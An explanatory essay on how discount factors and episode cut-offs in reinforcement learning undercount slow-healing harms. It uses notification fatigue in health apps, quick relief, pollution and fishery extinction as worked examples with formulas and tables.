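# Slow-Healing Harms and Short Discount Horizons in Reinforcement Learning

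## Discount factors, running costs and harms that heal slowly

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers use it to play games, steer robots, choose advertisements and decide when a health app should send a message. Nearly all of these agents discount the future, giving less weight to rewards and costs the further ahead they lie. This makes little difference when an action's consequences arrive within a few steps, but fatigue can take days or weeks to clear, and lost trust may take longer to recover. When an action brings a benefit today and a slow-healing harm later, discounting can remove most of the harm from the calculation while still counting the benefit in full. The agent then chooses the action more often than someone who added up the full consequences would.

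### One prompt a day

A phone assistant might decide each morning whether to prompt its user to go for a walk. The prompt makes a walk that day more likely, but it also adds a little annoyance, which fades over several weeks. HeartSteps, a physical-activity app on trial with people who have stage 1 hypertension, makes much the same choice five times a day. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), who designed its learning algorithm, write in *Personalized HeartSteps* that they expected a suggestion to help at once but lower later rewards, because users get used to suggestions or tire of them. Quick relief is a similar case, in which an action such as scratching an itch lowers discomfort now but adds a slower harm.

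The vocabulary for such problems comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which for the assistant might include the weather, yesterday's step count and the user's current annoyance, though an app may not be able to observe annoyance. The agent then takes an *action*, which is either to send or to stay silent. It receives a *reward*, a single number, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states, such as "send unless it is raining". The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state onwards. The goal of learning is to find a policy with high value.

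An assistant may run for years with no last day in view, so that total needs a rule that keeps it finite. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the usual one as a weighted sum:

G(t) = r(t) + gamma · r(t+1) + gamma² · r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and gamma, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future multiplies a reward or cost. At gamma = 0 only today counts. Close to 1, next month counts almost as much as today. Small differences in gamma compound quickly, as the weight of a cost at various distances shows:

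| Steps ahead | Weight at gamma = 0.9 | Weight at gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

For the daily assistant, the lower discount factor reduces the weight of annoyance the user will feel in fifty days to half a percent of its full value, and the higher one reduces it to 61 percent.

The *effective horizon*, H = 1/(1 - gamma), expresses this as a number of steps, 10 at gamma = 0.9 and 100 at gamma = 0.99. It is also the sum of all the weights, so a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of H. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call it a rule of thumb. It is only approximate, because a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond H, but practically none lies beyond several horizons. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to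 Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, describe gamma = 0.99 as a common choice for simulated robots, and their own tasks ran for up to two thousand steps. At that gamma, a reward of 1 a thousand steps away is worth about 0.00004.

### A harm that fades

To put the annoyance into the model, let u(t) be 1 on a day with a prompt and 0 on a day without, and let the *harm state* h(t) follow

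h(t+1) = a · h(t) + b · u(t).

The constant b is the annoyance that one prompt adds, and a is the fraction of existing annoyance left after a day without a new prompt. With b = 1 and a = 0.95, a single prompt adds one unit of annoyance. About half of that unit remains after two weeks and 5 percent after two months.

The *recovery time*, T = 1/(1 - a), is 20 days in this example. It has the same form as the effective horizon because it is also the sum of a geometric series, in this case the fractions of the annoyance that remain each day (1, a, a² and so on). One prompt therefore causes b · T = 20 unit-days of annoyance in total, spread thinly over many days. If the assistant sends a prompt every morning, annoyance rises towards 20 units, the level at which the 5 percent that fades each day equals the one unit that each prompt adds.

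This simple model assumes that harms add up and that each fades at the same rate however many came before it, which may well not be true of real irritation. Working systems still use it. Liao and colleagues gave HeartSteps a "dosage" variable that the app multiplies by 0.95 at each decision time, adding 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the previous decision time. They treat it as a proxy for burden and chose 0.95 using data from an earlier trial. Because HeartSteps decides five times a day, its recovery time of 20 steps is four days, compared with 20 days for the once-a-day assistant with the same constant. Steps and days are easy to confuse here, as they are with gamma.

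The designer still has to decide how the harm enters the reward. One way is a *running cost*, which at every step subtracts the harm present at that step multiplied by a *cost weight* that converts harm into units of reward. Suppose that the extra walking from a prompt is worth 1 and the cost weight is 0.1. Over its lifetime, a prompt then subtracts 0.1 × 20 = 2 from the reward, twice its benefit, so the assistant should not send it. An agent with gamma = 0.9 sends it anyway, because it counts only about a third of the harm and so sees a penalty below 1. This fraction, the discounted sum of the harm divided by the undiscounted sum, is the *counted share*. The agent therefore sends a prompt every morning, annoyance settles near 20, and from then on each day brings a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 2.

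The alternative is an *up-front charge*, which subtracts the whole expected harm, 2 in this example, on the day the assistant sends the prompt, so gamma doesn't shrink any of it. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes a case from Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth-brushing. Its algorithm is a bandit, a simple kind of learner that optimises only the immediate reward, so later harms don't affect its choices. The designers added a cost term to the reward to represent the delayed negative effects of sending messages. An up-front charge requires estimating b and T before the harm happens, whereas a running cost only requires measuring the harm as it occurs.

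Some designers would rather limit annoyance than choose a cost weight for it. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the agent maximises reward while keeping a cumulative cost, here the annoyance, within a *harm budget*. In *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021), the algorithm attaches a multiplier to each limit and adjusts it during learning, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit. The multiplier acts as a cost weight, but the designer sets only the limit and the algorithm finds the weight. The paper's limits apply to discounted costs, with the same gamma as the main objective, so a budget of this kind does not by itself correct the low weight that discounting gives to the later effects of slow-healing harms.

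### Steps and clock time

Gamma applies per step, and the developer chooses the interval between steps. Suppose the developers of the walking assistant switch it from daily to hourly decisions and leave gamma at 0.9. The effective horizon is still 10 steps, but it shrinks from 10 days to 10 hours. The weight on annoyance at this time tomorrow falls from 0.9 to 0.08. The user's annoyance takes just as long to fade as before, but the agent is now far more short-sighted about it, even though nobody changed the objective. Tallec and colleagues distinguish *algorithmic time*, the number of steps, from *physical time*, and point out that with a constant gamma the horizon in physical time falls towards zero as the steps get shorter.

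The remedy is to choose the horizon in clock time first and derive gamma from it:

gamma = exp(-step length / horizon in clock time).

With gamma = exp(-step/horizon), a ten-day horizon gives gamma = 0.905 for daily decisions and 0.9958 for hourly ones. A sixty-day horizon gives 0.983 and 0.9993. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses the same formula with a discount rate, lambda, in place of one over the horizon, so setting lambda to zero gives gamma = 1, which means no discounting. The formula closely matches H = 1/(1 - gamma) when the steps are short compared with the horizon. For daily steps and a ten-day horizon, 1/(1 - gamma) gives 10.5 days instead of 10.

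The fraction a and the running cost need converting along with gamma. The fraction a is per step, so 0.95 per day becomes 0.95 to the power 1/24, or about 0.998, per hour. The hourly running cost must be a twenty-fourth of the daily one, or the same annoyance will be penalized 24 times as heavily.

A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of a hundred days for an assistant that decides daily, but three seconds for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this dependence on step length by stating the discount per second. Their 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step for that robot. A per-second discount also helps when the gaps between decisions vary, as they would for an assistant that acts whenever the user picks up the phone. The exponent is then the time elapsed, including the first gap,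 which the usual sum leaves undiscounted. On a simulated servo task with irregular gaps, discounting the first gap too never did worse than the usual sum once both were properly tuned, and it sometimes did significantly better.

Keeping the clock-time horizon fixed preserves the agent's objective but does not guarantee the best learning. In a robot-arm test in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023), the best gamma at 16-millisecond steps was about 0.851. Using that value at other step lengths, with or without rescaling, beat a baseline of 0.99, but rescaling helped at shorter steps and hurt at longer ones. The test measured performance by undiscounted return and used gamma as a tuning parameter for learning rather than to express how much the next second matters.

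### Two reasons for discounting

A person may discount later outcomes because they judge that those outcomes matter less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore) lists an interest rate as one reading of gamma, and economists have worked out which preferences would justify discounting. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) traces the first set of axioms for discounted sums to Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. Pitis also argues that nobody has shown a fixed gamma to be a fair model of human preferences in general, and gives a counterexample. A walker follows a cliff forever along one of three paths, worth 100 (low), 0 (middle) and 50 (high), and can jump down a level but never climb back. If the routes that switch paths are also given unremarkable values, no fixed gamma below 1 in a three-state model reproduces all the values. With gamma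 at 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes rank the low path below the middle one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give a second reading of gamma, as the probability of surviving another step. Murphy likewise says that gamma reflects an assumption that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 - gamma. For the daily assistant, a gamma of 0.9 would mean a 10 percent chance each day that the user deletes the app, which the developer could check against the records. Even if that figure is right, it justifies discounting future benefits better than it justifies discounting harms that outlast the product. Deleting the app ends the prompts and the walks they would have caused, but it does not remove the annoyance the user already feels or restore their trust in the next health app.

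The survey's third reading, a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum, reflects a different reason for discounting: it makes the problem tractable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with bounded rewards and gamma below 1, the return is finite and the standard update of the value estimates is a contraction. Each update shrinks the largest error to at most gamma times its previous size, so repeated updates converge. This guarantee mostly doesn't hold with neural networks, but a lower gamma still tends to steady training. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a short horizon can also give better policies when data are scarce.

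In practice, researchers seem to discount mainly for this second reason. Kaelbling and colleagues named tractability as a dominant reason for the attention the discounted model had received. Li and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning nearly always uses discounting, even when the true goal is an undiscounted sum. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) attributes this substitution to numerical optimisation issues. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but reports that practitioners lower it for stability. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go furthest in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, calling the pursuit of discounted value "ultimately a solution method, not a problem definition". For tasks without an end, they prefer the *average criterion*, which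 scores a policy by its long-run reward per step with no discounting. By that measure, the assistant that prompts every morning averages −1 a day, so staying silent is better because it averages 0.

A discount factor chosen to make learning converge changes the objective just as much as one chosen because later harms are thought to matter less. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that "every damping introduces a time scale", and this is true whatever the damping is for. A designer who believes that annoyance in March matters less than annoyance in January can say so, and the user can object. But a designer may have set gamma = 0.99 only because it is the default in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) and in much other code. The agent then acts as if slow harms matter less, although nobody decided that they do. How far its choices go wrong depends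 on how the recovery time compares with the horizon.

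## How much of a slow harm a discounted sum counts

A healing harm shrinks to a fraction a of its size at every step, and a discounting agent also reduces the weight it gives the harm by a factor of gamma. The harm's contribution to the agent's total is therefore multiplied by a · gamma at each step, and adding up these contributions gives the amount of harm the agent counts. Except where a source is named, the formulas and figures below are this report's own calculations from the model h(t+1) = a · h(t) + b · u(t).

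### The counted share

Suppose the agent acts once, at step 0, when no harm is present. The harm state is b one step later, then a · b, then a² · b and so on. A running cost with a weight of 1 penalizes the agent by the harm state at each step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to b · T, or b / (1 - a), as in the walking example.

With discounting, the first charge becomes gamma · b and the second gamma² · a · b. Each later charge is gamma · a times the one before it, so the total is

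gamma · b / (1 - gamma · a).

The counted share is the second total divided by the first, or gamma · (1 - a) / (1 - gamma · a). Writing gamma as 1 - 1/H and a as 1 - 1/T turns this into

counted share = (H - 1) / (T + H - 1).

The size of the harm, b, has dropped out, and a cost weight would drop out too. Only the two time-scales matter:

| Recovery time T | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
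| 10 steps | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |

A horizon equal to the recovery time counts only about half of the harm. Counting 90 percent takes a horizon of about nine recovery times, and counting 95 percent takes about nineteen. The annoyance from the walking assistant's prompts has a recovery time of 20 days, so counting 90 percent of it takes a horizon of about six months, or a daily gamma of 0.9945.

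A horizon of 100 steps misses 9 percent of a harm with a recovery time of 10 because gamma starts reducing the weight of harm at the first step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. At gamma = 0.9, this is 29 steps if the fraction is 5 percent and 44 if it is 1 percent. An agent with H = 10 therefore gives some weight to harm well beyond ten steps, but it also undercounts harm within the first ten.

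The counted harm also has a ceiling. If b = 1 and H = 10, that ceiling is 9 units, the count for a harm that never heals. The agent counts 4.7 units when the recovery time is 10 steps, 8.3 when it is 100 and 8.9 when it is 1,000. It therefore treats a harm that takes 100 steps to heal as almost as bad as a permanent one, and gives little weight to either.

Environmental economists use the same equation for pollution that builds up. In the textbook chapter *Chapter 9 Regulation Over Time*, the stock of a pollutant is a fraction β of last period's stock plus new emissions. Emissions are efficient when the saving from one more unit equals the sum of the damages it causes, with each period's damage weighted by a power of δβ, the discount factor times the persistence of the pollutant. Because emissions in this model do damage in the same period, rather than one step later as in the harm model,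 the counted share becomes H / (T + H - 1). For H = 10 and T = 100, this is 9.2 percent instead of 8.3, so the difference in timing hardly matters when harms are slow.

### How far behaviour shifts

When the running cost is proportional to the harm, the agent compares a fixed benefit with a fixed counted harm, and prompts either every day or never. Undercounting the harm then either reverses that decision or leaves it unchanged. For many real harms, the cost probably grows faster than the harm, since a message irritates someone more if they are already irritated. Suppose each unit of action brings a benefit B and the cost at each step is (k/2) · h². An extra unit of harm then adds k · h to that cost, an amount that rises with the harm already present, so the agent settles somewhere between never prompting and prompting every day.

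At a steady level h, one more unit of action costs k · h times the sum of the harm it adds. The discounting agent increases its activity until

B = k · h · gamma · b / (1 - gamma · a),

whereas the best long-run level satisfies

B = k · h · b / (1 - a).

The two right-hand sides differ only in the counted share, so the agent's steady harm level is 1 / (counted share) times the best level, or 1 + T / (H - 1) times. With H = 10 and T = 100, it is about 12 times the best level.

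For the walking assistant, let B = 1 and k = 0.01, keep b = 1 and a = 0.95, and treat prompts as a daily rate, which can be fractional. The best steady level of annoyance is 5 units, which corresponds to one prompt every four days. An agent with gamma = 0.9 settles at about 16 units and prompts on four days out of five. In the long run, the best steady policy yields 0.125 a day, while the agent's policy loses 0.49 a day.

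Starting from no annoyance, both policies prompt every day at first, because the first few prompts do little harm. The better policy slows down after about six days, while the discounting agent keeps prompting daily for about a month before it starts to skip days. A one-week trial would therefore show almost no difference between them.

More generally, if the agent's harm level is m times the best one, its long-run payoff is 2m - m² times the best attainable payoff. This reaches zero at m = 2, where the discounted sum counts half of the harm. An agent whose horizon is shorter than the recovery time therefore does more harm than good in the long run. At m = 12, the loss is more than a hundred times the best attainable payoff. This figure depends heavily on the quadratic cost. With a cubic cost, the harm level would be 3.5 times the best one instead of 12 times, and the payoff would reach zero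 when the discounted sum counts a third of the harm.

Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, derived a similar condition in continuous time for a society that values consumption and dislikes pollution. With the capital stock held fixed, the optimal pollution level rises with the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which pollution decays. Discounting multiplies the marginal harm that society accepts by 1 + T/H. Their numerical example uses a discount rate of 0.05 and a decay rate of 0.1, which makes the factor only 1.5, because the pollution clears in half the planner's horizon.

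Their second model is closer to the walking assistant. It concerns substances such as the insecticide DDT, which helps farmers when they apply it but does harm as it accumulates. Above a critical stock, the best policy is to stop using the substance until natural decay brings the stock down, and then to resume gradually. The critical level depends largely on the decay rate. DDT decays so slowly that Keeler and colleagues thought a complete ban might be close to the best policy. They put noise at the other extreme, since it vanishes so quickly that there is no stock to manage.

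### Quick relief

In the examples so far, the benefit came at once. The benefit of quick relief fades as the harm does, but much faster. Suppose scratching an itch lowers the discomfort by 1, and half of this relief remains after each step (a = 0.5). Scratching also adds 0.05 of a second harm, skin damage, and 99 percent of that damage remains after each step (a = 0.99).

Without discounting, the relief adds up to 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the harm to 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, so the action is a bad one. The relief is much easier to notice, though. It exceeds the slow harm for the first five steps, and after that the harm is larger but never more than 0.05 at any one step. Discounting removes much more of the harm than of the relief:

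| Gamma | H | Relief counted | Harm counted | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.64 | 0.41 | act |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.81 | 0.80 | act |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.64 | act |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.96 | 2.49 | refrain |
| 1 | no limit | 2 | 5 | refrain |

The agent's preference flips at a gamma of about 0.984, a horizon of about 64 steps. The agent counts only 39 percent of the slow harm at that horizon, which is enough to change its preference because the full harm is two and a half times the relief.

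The closer the two totals are, the longer the horizon needed to rank them correctly. If the slow harm were 0.03 per action instead of 0.05, its total would be 3, and the ranking would flip at a horizon of about 195 steps. At 0.021 per action, its total would be 2.1 against 2, and the ranking would flip at almost 2,000 steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states the general result that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. In this example, the tasks that need very long horizons are also the ones where a mistake does the least damage per action, so a designer need not extend the horizon to get every near-tie right.

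Repeated use is just as misleading. For the first 50 steps, someone who takes the action at every step feels better than someone who abstains, because the relief reaches its full level of 2 almost at once while the slow harm is still building up. From step 51 the person taking the action feels worse. The running total of the difference stays positive until step 110, and in the long run that person is 3 units worse off at every step. An evaluation that stopped after 50 steps would favor the action even without discounting.

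Lengthening the horizon can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "hazard fork" in which the left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then minus 50, so its undiscounted total is zero. An agent with discount factor gamma values the right branch at 50 · gamma - 50 · gamma², which exceeds 10 when gamma lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the agent correctly picks the left branch, but only because it heavily discounts the gain of 50 as well as the later loss. A designer who raised gamma from 0.2 to 0.5 would see the choice get worse and might conclude that longer horizons don't help.

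### Episodes that stop too early

Setting gamma to 1 does not by itself cure the problem. Engineers often train agents in *episodes*, runs of limited length that start afresh when they end. If N steps remain after an action, the undiscounted sum of its harm stops after N terms:

b + a · b + … + a^(N-1) · b = b · (1 - a^N) / (1 - a).

With N steps left in the episode, the sum counts a share 1 - a^N of the harm, where a is the fraction that remains after each step. For a recovery time of 100 steps, this share is 10 percent with 10 steps left, 63 percent with 100 and 90 percent with about 230. The sum omits the rest unless the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the final state's value.

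The share of harm counted under a cut-off changes during the episode, unlike the share under discounting. The agent has good reason to be careful early on and almost none near the end, when most of the harm will fall after the cut-off. In a 100-step episode with actions spread evenly, the average counted share is only 37 percent for T = 100. An agent trained this way may learn to hold back for most of the episode and then act freely in the last few steps. If engineers deploy it without telling it how much time is left, it may act with a level of caution somewhere between the two.

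The harm state can be reset between episodes in a simulator, but not in a person. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about recommender systems. In its model, people enjoy an item less each time they receive it and recover their taste for it while receiving other things. Satiation follows nearly the same linear equation as the harm state here. Since nobody can reset a user's memory, the paper divides time into blocks of w steps and starts each block from the satiation left by earlier recommendations. That satiation affects the new block's results, but a planner that looks ahead only to the end of its current block still ignores the satiation its choices will leave for the next one.

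Leqi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much such a planner can lose compared with the best plan for the whole run. The bound grows with the square of the longest recovery time and shrinks roughly in proportion as the window w grows. Actual losses can be much smaller. In a 30-step simulation with five items, whose recovery times ranged from 2 to 5 steps, planning up to 15 steps at a time collected about as much reward as planning the whole run. The full plan took 1,610 seconds to compute, and the shorter ones took less than two. Short windows seem to save a lot of computation and lose little reward when recovery takes a few steps, but the simulation did not include anything that heals as slowly as the harms in the table above.

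Looking only one step ahead can even be optimal. Leqi and colleagues prove that when every item is equally attractive, equally tiring and equally quick to recover, no plan does better than choosing whichever item is best at the moment, which cycles through them all. Ignoring later satiation does no damage in that case because satiation affects every option alike. The walking assistant's two options are not alike, because one of them, silence, causes no harm.

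Climate researchers have compared fixed cut-offs with discount rates. The global warming potential, the standard measure for comparing greenhouse gases, adds up a gas's heating effect over a fixed period, usually 100 years, without discounting. In *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, Sarofim and Giordano (2018) calculated the ratio of the damage from a pulse of methane to the damage from a pulse of carbon dioxide at many discount rates, then looked for the period that would give the same ratio. The 100-year period matched a discount rate of 3.3 percent a year, and a 20-year period matched 12.6 percent.

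Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years in the atmosphere. After a century, the heating effect of a methane pulse has fallen to 0.04 percent of its initial value, while that of a carbon dioxide pulse is still at 22 percent. A 100-year period therefore captures nearly all of methane's effect but misses part of carbon dioxide's, and a shorter period makes methane look even worse by comparison. The matching discount rates cannot be applied directly to the harm model, because climate damages in the study grow with the economy. This growth, about 2.5 percent a year in the central case, offsets much of the discounting.

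### Why an up-front charge escapes

An up-front charge of b · T times the cost weight falls on the step when the agent acts, so it counts in full whatever the horizon. Discounting shrinks the charge for an action next week, but it shrinks that action's immediate benefit by the same factor, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

In the quick-relief example, an agent with gamma = 0.9 and an up-front penalty of 5 weighs 5 against a relief of 1.64 and refrains. The agent slightly undercounts the relief, which is still spread over time, so it is too cautious and would also refuse an action with a total harm of 1.8, which is worth taking. The bias grows if the benefit is slow too. If a prompt helped build a walking habit with a recovery time of 100 steps, an agent with H = 10 would count all of the harm but 8 percent of that benefit. A designer who counts slow harms up front should therefore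 count slow benefits up front as well.

The charge also has to replace the running cost for the same harm. If the designer keeps both, the total includes the full harm plus the counted share of it. Because the charge is proportional to the estimated recovery time T, an estimate that is twice too high doubles the charge. This is a weakness, but with H = 10 and T = 100 the running cost is too low by a factor of 12, so even a rough estimate can be an improvement. Dividing the running cost's weight by the counted share would also correct the total in this simple model, and it needs the same estimate.

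A fixed penalty per action fits best when each action adds the same harm. With the quadratic cost, a prompt does more harm when the user is already annoyed, so a fixed penalty will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

### Harms that saturate, cross a threshold or never heal

The steady state above balances the benefit of acting against the harm, adjusted for discounting and decay. *Optimal harvesting of environmental bads* describes the corresponding balance for pollution as part of "the well-behaved world of economics textbooks". Real harms can behave differently, which can make the counted-share formula's estimates too pessimistic or much too optimistic.

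Some harms have a ceiling. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) models people who get used to an advertisement or health message and recover when it stops. Each person's state follows a linear equation but stays within a fixed range, so it saturates. Suppose the walking assistant's user can't be more than 10 units annoyed. Once annoyance reaches 10, skipping one prompt lowers it to 9.5 the next day, and the following prompt returns it to 10. Skipping the prompt saves half a unit-day of annoyance instead of the 20 it would save without a ceiling, so an agent that considers one prompt at a time will estimate little benefit from stopping.

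Only a long break helps, and its benefits come late. If the cost weight is 0.15, prompting every day at the ceiling yields 1 - 1.5 = -0.5 a day forever. Stopping gives up the walks and leaves the user annoyed for weeks, but the daily loss then fades to zero. An agent that chooses between always prompting and never prompting needs a horizon of about 15 days to stay silent with a fresh user, and 41 days with a user already at the ceiling. With a horizon between the two, it would leave the fresh user alone but keep prompting the one at the ceiling.

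A ceiling on the penalty can have a similar effect. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) use a linear state to describe a patient's engagement, and they penalize low engagement with an S-shaped curve that levels off. The penalty represents the risk of dropping out, which the model does not include directly. Where the curve is steep, a further loss of engagement adds a lot to the penalty, but for a patient whose engagement is already very low, it adds almost nothing. An agent with this objective could reasonably give up on such patients, even with a discount factor close to 1. Pulick and colleagues leave both the size of the penalty and the discount factor for the designer to tune.

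Thresholds are more dangerous, because recovery can slow down as harm accumulates. *Optimality of irreversible pollution accumulation* (Tahvonen and Withagen, 1996) was motivated by lakes, where heavy pollution can destroy the natural processes that clean the water. In its model, pollution stops decaying beyond a critical level. Recovery time lengthens as the harm approaches that level and then becomes infinite. The share of the harm that a discounted sum counts therefore falls towards zero near the critical level, where caution matters most.

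In their analysis, a planner should stay below the critical level if the present value of the permanent damage from one more unit of pollution at that level is at least as large as the benefit from the first unit of emissions. This present value is the damage per unit of time divided by the discount rate. It grows without limit as the discount rate falls towards zero, so a planner who hardly discounts never crosses the critical level. A high discount rate or a high initial level of pollution can make crossing optimal.

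Two very different plans can each be better than any slight variation on them, so adding up the effects of small changes is not enough to choose between them. In a numerical example with a discount rate of 0.2, Tahvonen and Withagen start with a pollution stock of 166.5, which stops decaying if it reaches 200. One plan lowers the stock towards 100 and keeps it recoverable. The other lets it pass 200 after about 9.6 units of time and climb towards 367, by the paper's formula. The two plans have the same present value, even though the paper's benefit and damage functions imply that the first ends up gaining about 110 per unit of time and the second losing about 807.

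A harm that never heals has a = 1, and its undiscounted total is infinite. The discounting agent still gives it a finite total, b · (H - 1), so at H = 10 a permanent loss of one unit per step counts the same as nine undiscounted steps of that loss. The average criterion instead rejects every trade of a single benefit for a permanent harm, because the benefit adds nothing to the long-run average, whatever its size, while the harm lowers it permanently. An up-front penalty must also be finite, and b · T is not finite when a = 1. The designer could instead use the harm per day multiplied by the number of days the person is likely to live with it.

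## When a longer horizon changes the best policy

Economists studied quick gains from slowly recovering resources long before reinforcement learning existed, and their oldest worked-out case is the fishery. A fish stock regrows if people leave enough of it in the water, so every catch brings income today but leaves fewer fish for later. In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a single private owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however heavily that owner discounted the future. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that the mathematician Colin Clark disputed this in 1971 and again in two 1973 articles. He showed that, under special circumstances, a rational sole owner could profit most by driving the stock to the brink of extinction.

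### Clark's condition

The core of the argument is one comparison. An owner can sell a tonne of fish today or leave it in the sea, where it grows to 1 + g tonnes by the next step. If the price stays the same and fishing costs nothing, waiting is worth gamma · (1 + g) today. Selling now is therefore better whenever

gamma · (1 + g) < 1.

The same comparison applies to every other tonne, so the owner sells the whole stock. At gamma = 0.9, the owner sells any stock that grows by less than 11 percent a step. At gamma = 0.99, the threshold is about 1 percent. The owner keeps the stock only if the effective horizon H is longer than 1 + 1/g steps, where g is the stock's growth rate per step.

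Real stocks grow more slowly as they approach the most that their waters can support. In the model that Clark published with Gordon Munro in 1975, yearly growth is r · x · (1 - x/G), where x is the stock, G is its natural maximum and r is the growth rate when fish are few. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many are left, the owner keeps the stock at the level where one more fish adds to yearly growth at exactly the discount rate, δ:

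r · (1 - 2x/G) = δ.

For a species with r = 20 percent a year, the equation gives these results:

| Discount rate per year | Stock kept, as share of maximum | Catch, as share of largest sustainable catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 19% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% or more | 0% | 0% |

When the discount rate δ exceeds the growth rate r, the equation has no solution. If even the last fish would sell for more than it costs to catch, the most profitable plan is then to catch every fish. Clark also gave a more rigorous version of this result, which requires δ to be more than twice r.

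The two 1973 articles caused a stir, but according to Munro and Sumaila, many economists regarded the result as a curiosity with little bearing on real fisheries. *The economics of species extinction* (Fraser, Roberts and Brock, 2023) describes Timothy Swanson's 1994 extension of the result to land animals, in which people keep a species at the level where its return equals the discount rate. A slow-growing species then looks like "an inferior asset", and its owners replace it with something that pays better.

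### Trust as a stock

Like a fish stock, a user's trust in an app builds slowly, and the app can use it up. If the app marks a trivial notification as urgent, the user opens it today because earlier urgent notifications deserved attention, but is then a little less inclined to open the next one. Suppose that trust regrows by 3 percent a day. An agent with gamma = 0.9 values a unit of trust saved until tomorrow at 0.9 × 1.03 = 0.927 of a unit used now, so it uses up all the trust immediately. Saving becomes the better policy at a horizon of about 34 days. *The Economic Incentives Underlying Resource and Environmental Depletion* (Clark and Yoshimura, 2015) extends the comparison much further, treating the global economic crisis of the time as an analogue of short-term harvesting.

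The analogy is loose in at least two places. A fish stock regrows in proportion to what is left, so a nearly exhausted one recovers very slowly. In the walking assistant's harm model, recovery is fastest when the harm is greatest, because 5 percent of the remaining annoyance fades each day. If trust recovers like a fish stock, it is most at risk when it is nearly gone, whereas a long enough silence will always repair it if it recovers the way the annoyance fades.

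The two cases also differ in where the discount rate comes from. Clark's owner can put the proceeds in a bank, where they earn more than the fish would have, and really does end up richer. A developer who sets gamma to 0.9 for steadier training is implicitly using a discount rate of 11 percent a day, even though clicks can't be invested to earn that return. The agent still runs down the user's trust as if they could.

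### When heavy discounting does not exhaust the stock

Clark's condition compares only the discount rate with the growth rate, but his critics found that several other factors matter, including the cost of catching the last fish. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) responds to a model by Vernon Smith in which slow growth alone could make extinction optimal. In Smith's model, fish are harder to catch when few are left, but each worker catches more when fewer others are fishing. If fishing is ever profitable, a small enough crew can therefore keep making a profit however few fish remain. Sinn kept the first assumption but replaced the second with one from H. S. Gordon's work on fisheries, that the catch per worker depends only on the stock. The cost of catching a fish then rises without limit as the stock shrinks, so below some level fishing loses money and even an owner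 with no interest in the future would stop.

Sinn also named the exceptions. Herding fish such as the Peruvian anchovy may stay easy to catch down to the last shoal. Other species have a minimum viable population, and if fishing is still profitable below that level, the owner can doom the species before high costs stop the fishing.

In 2007, Grafton and colleagues claimed in *Science* that real fisheries face no threat of optimal extinction, even at high discount rates. Clark's group disputed this, and the argument has never quite ended. The disagreement was about the sum of two exponents in the catch formula, one for fishing effort and one for stock size. If the sum is more than 1, extinction is not optimal at any discount rate. If it is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Munro and Sumaila report that Grafton's group, re-examining one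 of its own fisheries, estimated a sum of exactly 1. Outside fisheries economics, Fraser and colleagues find many researchers who doubt that harvesting often finishes off a species without some habitat loss, because hunting the last few animals costs too much.

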